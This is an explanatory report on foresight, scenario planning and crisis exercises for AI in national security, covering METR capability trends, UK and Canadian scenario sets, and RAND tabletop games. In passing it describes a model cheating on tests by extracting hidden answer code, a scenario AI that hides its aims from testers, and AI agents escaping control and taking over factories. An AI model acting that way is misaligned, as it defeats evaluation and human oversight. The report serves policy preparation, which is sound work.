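# Foresight Exercises and Rapid Policy Updates for AI and National Security

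## What foresight is and why AI makes policy go out of date

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Governments have long used it for defence and energy, and in the past few years they have applied it to artificial intelligence. Its methods include written scenarios, crisis exercises, wargames and forecasts, all meant to help people who must decide before the facts are known.

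Suppose a company tells an official in a security ministry that it will release a new *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at the time, in three weeks. The model is good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the company cannot rule out that a small criminal group could use it to cause a blackout. The official can let the release go ahead, ask the company to give grid operators access a month before everyone else, or press for a delay. If it is an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, she has to act before the release, because the developer cannot control how the model is used afterward.

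She will have little evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks chosen to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The company's predicament is also familiar. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI put extra safeguards on GPT-5 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

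The official could ask for a *forecast*, a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 3 per cent chance that an attack using this model cuts power to 100,000 homes before next June. She could read a *scenario*, a coherent account of one possible future, not presented as the likely one. Or she could hold a *tabletop exercise*, a discussion in which participants take official roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding crisis. During the exercise, the organisers might hand out an *inject*, new information that forces a fresh decision, such as news that someone has stolen the model's parameters. If a second team plays the criminals, and each side's decisions change what the other faces, the exercise becomes a *wargame*. Afterwards the organisers write an *after-action report*, which records what the participants decided and what the organisers concluded.

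Three weeks is too short for most of this, so foresight helps her only if someone ran the exercise last year and it produced results.

### Forecasting, warning and contingency planning

Forecasts are easy to check because they answer questions that can later be settled, but they don't cover events that nobody thought to ask about. In intelligence warning, analysts watch a known threat, such as a hacking group, for signs that it is about to act. Contingency planners assume one event, such as a regional blackout, and decide who will do what when it happens. People use foresight earlier, and consider a wider range of events, to ask which ones deserve a plan and whether a policy that suits one future would fail badly in another.

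*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes the gap that foresight is supposed to fill. It argues that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces could take. If so, working out the worst plausible outcomes of known trends would have helped more than predicting trends better. However, these cases were picked in hindsight. Nobody keeps a list of the trends that officials foresaw and that came to nothing, and planning for all of those would have cost a great deal.

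### Where the methods came from

Wargaming is the oldest of these methods. Prussian officers played *Kriegsspiel*, with maps, dice and an umpire, from the 1820s, and the US Naval War College took up gaming in the 1880s. After the Second World War, analysts at RAND, a research organisation with its roots in the US Air Force, had to think about a kind of war that nobody had fought. Herman Kahn, a physicist there, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and what would be left. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) appalled many readers, but it gave them specific claims to argue about.

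The oil company Shell introduced scenarios to business planning in the early 1970s. Before the oil embargo of October 1973, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at Shell described a future in which producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Much of what people know about this success comes from Wack's own later account, so it is weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests.

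### Deep uncertainty

Kahn had no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate how often they start. Analysts now call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contrasts it with risk and holds that more data or calculation will not resolve it. That is a little too strong for AI, because testers can find out whether a model breaks into a copy of a grid control system. They have much less evidence about who will use a model to attack a real system and how well the defenders will cope.

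Specialists do disagree at this basic level. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who could not agree on whether a loss of control over advanced AI would even be visible before it mattered, or what form it would take. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.)

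An official can still act sensibly without knowing exactly how likely each scenario is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the model at once causes no harm if the grid operators repair their systems before the criminals attack, and 100 units of harm if the criminals get there first. Giving operators early access causes 5 units of harm if they finish first and 30 if they don't. A delay causes 20 either way. If *p* is the probability that the criminals come first, the expected harm is 100*p* for immediate release, 5 + 25*p* for early access and 20 for delay. Early access therefore has the least expected harm whenever *p* is between about 7 and 60 per cent, so two advisers who put *p* at 10 and 50 per cent would both recommend it. A measure worth taking in all or most of the scenarios considered, such as drilling grid staff to restart the system by hand, is called a *no-regret action*.

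Forecasters can fairly object that whoever chooses the delay is acting as if *p* were above 60 per cent, even if she never writes the number down, and that an unstated probability is harder to correct. But forecasting assigns probabilities only to futures that someone has already listed. If the real danger is a third future, in which the operators' own copy of the model causes the blackout, estimating *p* more carefully will not reveal it. This is a reason to run exercises before forecasting.

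### From an exercise to a changed rule

Six links join an exercise to a policy that stays up to date.

1. Exercise. Officials rehearse the blackout. The rehearsal is worth little if the people who would take the real decision send their deputies.
2. Finding. The after-action report states that nobody knew who could order early access for grid operators. Organisers can mistake a quirk of their own script for a fact about the world.
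3. Indicator. An *indicator* is something observable that shows which future is becoming more likely, such as the share of known grid flaws that new models can exploit in tests. What is easy to measure may have little to do with the danger.
4. Trigger. A *trigger* is a level of an indicator at which a named body has agreed in advance to act or to reconsider. If that body sets it too high, the harm arrives first, and if too low, people learn to ignore it.
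5. Decision. The body acts, often by *recalibration*: changing the settings of an existing policy, such as a threshold, scope or deadline, in response to new evidence. It may turn out to lack the legal power, or the nerve.
6. Review. Somebody checks whether the decision worked and whether the indicator and trigger still fit. The review can come so late that the technology has moved on.

Few ministries can run the tests behind the third link themselves, so they rely on an *expert body*, a standing organisation inside or outside the state that gives governments technical evidence or advice. The chain also works only if every link holds. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in four.

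### The pace problem in numbers

AI puts most strain on the last link. The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. That time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, an official who reviewed her rule once a year would find models completing tasks about 15 times as long as those they could complete when she wrote it. Foresight work has trouble keeping up too. The same office developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025.

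METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended. The testers run each model on each task several times and fit a curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed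 at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Using the ends of that interval in the same calculation, the yearly change would be between tenfold and nearly fortyfold. The figure is uncertain partly because the testers had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

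The 4-minute end also has problems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Almost three of the 7.5 doublings fall in that easier range. The starting date also makes the trend look faster. METR puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so the best score had barely risen in the year before the count begins. Counting from 2023 lengthens the doubling time to about four and a half months.

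| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Review interval that keeps growth to fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 months |
| From 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 7 times | 9 months |
| From 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 17 times | 6 months |
| March 2024 to February 2026 (Government Office for Science) | about 93 days | 15 times | 6 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a rule updated once a year falls well behind. The doubling time is also more reliably estimated than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Governments therefore have better evidence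 for deciding how often to review a rule, which depends on the doubling time, than for deciding where to set a threshold, which depends on the horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. A working week, about 40 hours, is more than three times the figure the British government published in June, though the task suite has changed and most of its human times are estimates. Forty hours is also about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative,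 but it has held up better than she expected.

Models lag behind on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer than those on the companies' real work, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a yearly review is less inadequate for policies on subjects such as AI in intelligence analysis. This offers little reassurance to the official with the power stations, because whether an attack on software works can be checked, and models have improved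 fastest on checkable tasks.

AI progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR study of Anthropic found capabilities now advance about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors had found most informative.

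One remedy is to hold a review whenever the horizon has, for instance, quadrupled, instead of on a fixed date. This requires someone to keep measuring the horizon. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure each model and does not promise to cover them all. In its 2026 listing, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

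## How governments build and use scenarios for AI

Officials who don't know how fast AI will improve can still check whether a policy would work at several speeds. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of scenarios for this purpose, both looking ahead to 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set, which the office wrote quickly for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. GO-Science published the second set in June 2026.

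### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The office began with desk research and workshops, consulting more than 70 experts. It listed 27 important factors that were hard to predict, such as whether developers would have enough computing power and whether researchers could explain what goes on inside a model. GO-Science then grouped these into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

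Next the team gave each uncertainty an axis with two extremes, both plausible for 2030. The access axis, for example, runs from big technology companies controlling the best models to start-ups and open-source developers having a large share. Two extremes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, rather than the five most likely. After the vote, the writers added back detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis and turning it into a story.

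The team got from 32 to 13 using *morphological analysis*, a way of finding which values of several variables can occur together. In the central step, the analysts compare values two at a time and discard every combination that contains an impossible pair. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes this step as weeding out incompatible relationships.

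For the official worried about power stations, three variables with two values each would be enough. They are whether the best model is open-weight or closed, whether its developer can cut off a user who misuses it, and whether attacks with it are rare or common. These give eight combinations and twelve pairs of values to check. "Open-weight" and "can cut off" contradict each other, because the user already has the parameters, which rules out two combinations. A group might also decide that attacks will stay rare wherever the developer can cut attackers off, which would rule out one more and leave five.

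The point about open weights is a matter of logic, but the point about rare attacks is a judgment, and it could be wrong because a developer cannot cut off an attacker it hasn't noticed. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese espionage campaign had used Anthropic's own closed model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) allows analysts to strike out a pair on logical or empirical grounds, and also on normative ones if they label them clearly. The future a group most needs to think about may be one it finds merely implausible.

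Ritchey says the method typically rules out 90 or even 99 per cent of combinations, compared with 59 per cent in the British case. The British team had five axes with two ends each, which made 40 pairs to check but only 32 combinations, so it could almost as easily have read through every combination. Checking pairs saves more work when each axis has more points. The 2026 set has six axes with five points each, which make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

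### The 2026 update

For the new set, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government, and rewrote the evidence from scratch. It separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which brought the number of critical uncertainties to six. It also sorted the scenarios into three trajectories for AI capability by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most of these tasks, and if progress takes off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

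| Scenario | Closest match in the 2023 set | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

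A 5 for access means that open and closed models are about equally capable, and a 5 for security means that AI stays under control and misuse is less frequent and less severe. The scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030, so even systems that score 1 for capability are well ahead of those of mid-2026.

In the 2023 set, the two scenarios with open access scored 1 and 2 for safety and the three with closed access scored 4 or 5, so a reader could easily conclude that closed models are safe. The update fixed this weakness by combining closed models with the worst security score in *Take-Off*.

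But the office also dropped a useful case. The 2023 set included *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which anyone could use the most capable systems. The office merged it into *Take-Off*, where the leading developers have stopped releasing open weights. In the new set, open models are strongest only where progress has slowed. They also gain ground in *Augmented Growth*, but that scenario has the best security. No scenario combines fast progress, strong open models and weak security, even though open models trail closed ones by only about three months, according to the office's own evidence.

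### Two Canadian sets

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), derive the workshop's five scenarios from three variables: five rates of progress, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, a few or one). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

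Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They left out AI at roughly human level because they expected *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, to follow almost at once. In *AI Stall*, AI barely improves but spreads everywhere. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI does much of the work people do at computers and may be one breakthrough away from matching them at everything. In *Hypercompetition*, humans control two or more superintelligences. In *Hyperpower*, they control one, and in *Rogue ASI* they have lost control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included the two scenarios where people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them.

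The discussion raised concerns that a capability test would miss. Participants considering an American monopoly on superintelligence named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. They also thought the mere belief that somebody had superintelligence could start a conflict. These are the opinions of a small group after a few hours' talk and don't show that any state would act this way, but they give intelligence analysts something to look for.

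Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. Its four scenarios are about daily life. In *AI everywhere all at once*, sensors and software judge people almost wherever they go. In *Wired for connection*, people let AI companions decide whom they meet. In *Algorithms in the shadows*, institutions rely on faulty systems that nobody answers for, and in *Automation's ripples and riptides*, employers dismiss staff and then ask them back. The centre presents much of this through comics and invented documents, such as a letter from 2035 in which an insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 because its AI had overcharged him. The scenarios hardly mention national security, but a security ministry could use them to ask how a blackout would affect people who can no longer manage without AI. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories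 through 2030* also has four scenarios, which describe how far AI advances or slows down.

### No-regret actions and necessary bets

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort possible policies by how many of their scenarios each would help in. Their no-regret actions include hardening computer systems against attack, monitoring AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A *necessary bet* is a measure that a government would need to prevent the worst outcome of one scenario, but that may be wasted in the others. They list competition law to stop one company from taking everything for *Hyperpower*, and "kill switches" and emergency stockpiles for *Rogue ASI*.

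The conventional advice is to take the no-regret actions now and develop the bets only far enough that they are ready if needed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could improve suddenly and leave no time to build a kill switch or negotiate a treaty. They also consider the downsides of acting now modest compared with the potential harm.

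But they do not estimate what the measures would cost, and some of the bets conflict. For *AI Stall* they recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption, and for *Precarious Precipice* they recommend international limits on AI adoption. A government can prepare for both but cannot fully carry out both. Their argument is most convincing for bets that take a long time to prepare and cost little to abandon, such as an emergency plan or a draft treaty. It is much weaker for a legal cap on automation, which would be expensive if AI stalled.

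### Testing a policy against the UK scenarios

*Stress-testing*, or wind-tunnelling, means examining how a proposed policy would perform in each scenario. In the UK Government Office for Science's worksheet *Policy Stress-testing*, participants work in groups on a single scoping question. They identify which features of each future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the government should start, stop or adapt today.

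A government outside the United States might rely on early access to AI models. In this scenario, three American developers let its testers examine each new model four weeks before release, and the testers tell grid operators which flaws in the operators' software the model can exploit. Models from other developers reach the same level later, so the warning time for those is four weeks plus the lag. If the lag is three months, operators have about four months before criminals can download an equally capable model.

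In *Slow Burn* the arrangement mostly works. Progress slows after 2028, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. But open models narrow the gap and other countries become more competitive, so the four months shrink and the three partners account for less of the danger.

The agreement fails in *Open Frontier*, where companies in many countries compete at the frontier and open models have almost caught up with closed ones. Developers outside the agreement don't have to give the testers a preview, so the testers may first learn of a dangerous model when it is released. Criminals can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, and AI can by then run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Western rules have little influence on the leading Chinese developers. The government's testers would still get their four weeks with every American model, so they might well report that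 the system was working.

Early access works best in *Augmented Growth*, where allies share safety standards and AI helps defenders stop most large attacks. Its weakness there is that nobody can confirm whether every country is complying.

A four-week preview looks even more useful in *Transformation Economy*. Two American companies have nearly the whole market and open models trail by around 18 months, so the preview would give about 19 months of warning. But the government relies on two foreign companies, and its access may depend on its relations with Washington. The office adds that the United States could later nationalise them and restrict access to their best systems.

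In *Take-Off*, the US government and its leading companies jointly control the best models. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months after the US government does, and the public gets it several months after that. British testers would therefore have far more than four weeks. The extra time would help them little, and they could still pass a dangerous model, because the leading system hides its aims from testers and its misbehaviour looks like a series of isolated faults.

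The government would need a different fix for each failure. For *Open Frontier*, it could test open models the day they come out. For *Transformation Economy*, it could write its access into a treaty. For *Take-Off*, it would need evidence of what goes on inside a model, since good behaviour in tests proves little. Helping grid operators patch flaws faster, whoever built the model, would be of some use in all five futures, so it is the no-regret action.

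The results of a stress test depend on which scenarios people run. When the UK health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. That may be reasonable for hospitals, but a security ministry that kept only those three would leave out the scenario in which open models make early access nearly useless.

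### Backcasting and shocks

*The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide to foresight methods, includes backcasting, in which people start from a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. This helps them look beyond what is easiest to do this year.

The official might set a goal that by 2030, grid operators repair every serious flaw before anyone can download a model able to exploit it. To meet that goal, operators must be able to install repairs within days by 2029. By 2028 they need a copy of the control system for testing repairs safely, and by 2027 someone has to be testing new open models against grid software, so she should ask for the money now. She would also mark which steps her government controls, such as the budget, and which it can only influence, such as how long developers wait before they release open weights. She should also stress-test the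 plan, because a plan like this can look more certain than it is. If open models catch up with closed ones, for example, repairs that take days may be too slow.

The Government Office for Science also recommends testing plans against shocks, in which a policy fails when it was expected to work, a trend stops when it was expected to continue, or something unexpected happens. One example is the failure of the checks that governments and leading developers have agreed on, because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its uses. That would undermine early access in any of the five scenarios.

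### Objections to the method

The UK office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, so a minister with money for one measure cannot tell whether to spend it on preparing for *Open Frontier* or *Take-Off*. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would answer that governments would be irresponsible not to have plans for human-level AI or superintelligence even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years. This is a good argument for cheap preparation. But a measure that would halve the harm in a future with a 5 per cent chance is worth paying for only if that harm would otherwise be more than 40 times the measure's cost. Many dangers would pass this test, and no government can pay to prevent them all, so each eventually has to compare likelihoods.

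Both UK sets leave out anything the UK government itself might do, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. GO-Science admits that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. The omission does limited damage for Britain, because decisions in the United States and China have more influence on frontier development, but an American set built the same way would leave out the most influential government. A written scenario also cannot show how others would respond to a policy. For instance, a developer might resent a long preview and release its model in another country first. Officials are more likely to discover that in a role-played crisis, where other participants can react to their decisions.

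Scenario sets also become outdated quickly. In the 2023 set, the low extreme for capability in 2030 was AI limited to "call and response" with human oversight. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with minimal human help, so AI had already passed the low extreme for 2030. The new set may soon be outdated too. On its middle trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or more. If the trend that Faisal reported in November holds, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a month, or roughly 170 hours of work, by the middle of 2027, at least when the tasks are easily checked.

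The office tries to slow this ageing by describing outcomes, such as the tasks at which people still beat AI, instead of particular models. The appliedAI Institute keeps revising *Preparing for the Age of AI*, its German outlook on the next 36 months. Software looks for new developments and experts review the results, most recently on 6 August 2026. But with constant revision, two departments that test their policies in different months may be testing them against different futures, whereas the UK office wants its scenarios to be a common baseline for the whole government.

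A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that even professional forecasters gave a higher probability to two events happening together than to one of them alone, which is logically impossible. Each UK scenario now fixes six scores. If each score independently had an even chance of being correct, the whole scenario would come true one time in 64. Frightening details may also be easiest to remember, since members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

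Scenario writers can argue that officials rarely prepare for what they cannot imagine, and that offering several contrasting scenarios keeps any one from being mistaken for a forecast. The contrast helps only if officials read all of them, so a department short of time would do better to shorten the scenarios than to drop some. To test an early-access policy, it needs few details about each future beyond how far open models lag behind closed ones, who controls access to the closed models, and whether a model can deceive its testers.

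## How AI crisis exercises are run and what they have found

Crisis exercises put officials in situations that testing a policy against a written scenario does not, such as having to win over a sceptical treasury minister or advise a president an hour after learning that 26 people are dead.

### Tabletop exercises, wargames and drills

Tabletop exercises, wargames and drills would each test a proposal to disconnect the power grid's control systems from the internet in a different way. In a tabletop exercise, officials discuss whether to do it. In a wargame, a team playing criminals responds, perhaps by attacking through an engineer's laptop instead. In a drill, grid staff actually disconnect the systems while someone times them, and they may discover that the only person with the password is away.

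*Exercise Descriptions*, by the US disaster agency FEMA, puts drills in a separate class of exercises in which people take real actions, such as calling up staff or moving equipment. RAND's exercises on AI are tabletop exercises, so they can show what officials would recommend but not whether anyone could carry out those recommendations.

### The "Day After" format

RAND used its "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer attacks in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts that participants faced a conflict with Iran set at the turn of the century, and that analysts ran the exercise six times between January and June, revising it as they went.

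The organisation's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now uses a two-hour version to study *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI is often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, but experts disagree about the definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the US government is unlikely to make most of its AGI policy in advance. They expect it to respond to one crisis after another. If so, it can at least rehearse some of those crises.

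In *Robot Insurgency*, 10 to 16 participants play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They need no preparation. Each represents the interests of a post, such as secretary of state, but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that anything the briefing leaves out is the same as today.

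In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants question the expert, and then the facilitator leads them through their goals, their options and the possible consequences. Their fictional staff have prepared options including military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. The committee must recommend a response to the president.

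The second turn is set a week later and opens with the main inject. Investigators have found that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands. The committee decides again, and then the facilitator asks what it now thinks of its first recommendation. In some runs, participants also backcast, working out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

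Notetakers record the discussion under three headings: the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wished somebody had written. For example, if a participant asks whether China is behind the attack, the notetaker records attribution as a key issue. The analysts may then list a way to trace AI agents to their owners as a missing capability. The analysts compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report. Notetakers also record needs that participants only imply, so the final list is partly the analysts' interpretation.

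The second turn is the same whatever the committee decides in the first. Even if the committee orders an immediate shutdown of every robot in the country, the agents still control factories a week later. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes "decision games", which last an hour or two and in which players' choices do not affect the story. The "Day After" exercises are closer to these than to a wargame. They are a good way to learn what officials want to know but a poor test of whether a decision would work. To address part of this, Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, and see how much it helps.

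The format takes few enough resources to repeat often. Girven, writing for the RAND team in autumn 2025, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, including one called *Cyber Surprise*, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

### Robot Insurgency: who did this?

Fifty people took part in the four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, which began in spring 2025. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The fourth run is therefore much better evidence of how officials would react, but Smith and colleagues don't say which runs each finding came from.

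Every group argued about who was responsible, because almost every other decision depended on the answer, including whether the United States should mobilise against China or ask for its help. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted China in an international coalition. If AI agents were acting on their own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

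Participants were bound to ask who the attacker was, since the script withheld it. A more informative finding is that their preferred responses were incompatible. A government that guessed the wrong attacker might need help from a country it had just threatened. Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to act more aggressively, so poor attribution and poor warning could worsen each other's effects.

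They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but none knew how the government would do it. They couldn't tell which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, many of which may be foreign. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case an attacker had already taken over the software. In the two runs that discussed this in detail, others worried about security and civil rights. Their concern was reasonable, because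 an attacker who gained control of a national network of shutdown switches could use it to do what the government feared.

The second turn made participants even less confident. They wanted to attack the AI agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could also wreck the equipment they were trying to save. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so officials might be unable to coordinate a response. Every group wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before a crisis. Many participants thought that once agents had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

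Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public, and participants disagreed. Some wanted citizens to help, even by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others thought this would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

### Two Moonshots: racing China or reaching an understanding

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of *Two Moonshots*, a scenario with no attack or deaths. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its own system has crossed a threshold that the company says is AGI.

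Participants couldn't verify either claim. China's deadline might have been propaganda or wishful thinking, and the company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies before one asked for help. To speed up American progress, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

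Participants disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an entente, an informal understanding between the two countries. They also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who thought it would wanted more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal processes.

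Someone who thinks AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage but might also escape control has strong reasons both to race and to negotiate. To choose between racing and negotiating, she would need to know how long the advantage would last, how much an agreement would reduce the danger, and whether China would keep it.

Predd and colleagues found that participants disagreed about how much time the government had partly because they defined AGI differently. Congress may have time to hold hearings if the company has built a system that can do most office work, but may not if the system can rapidly make itself superhuman. A government could resolve at least this part of the disagreement in advance by asking companies to report specific capabilities instead of announcing AGI.

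### Viral Uplift, and exercises about business

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in *Robot Insurgency*. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

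Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This is close to a no-regret action, because a system that detects an artificial outbreak early would also detect a natural one. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring biological weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

Participants disagreed over whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups. If AI mainly helps organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, intelligence agencies can watch those organisations and leave most users of AI alone. If it lets people unknown to those agencies build biological weapons, the case for restricting models is stronger, even though restrictions would hamper science and commerce. Evidence of how much models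 help people at different skill levels would therefore do more to resolve the dispute than another exercise.

Participants also had trouble deciding at what point a biological threat should lead to escalation, and what might deter the states and groups involved.

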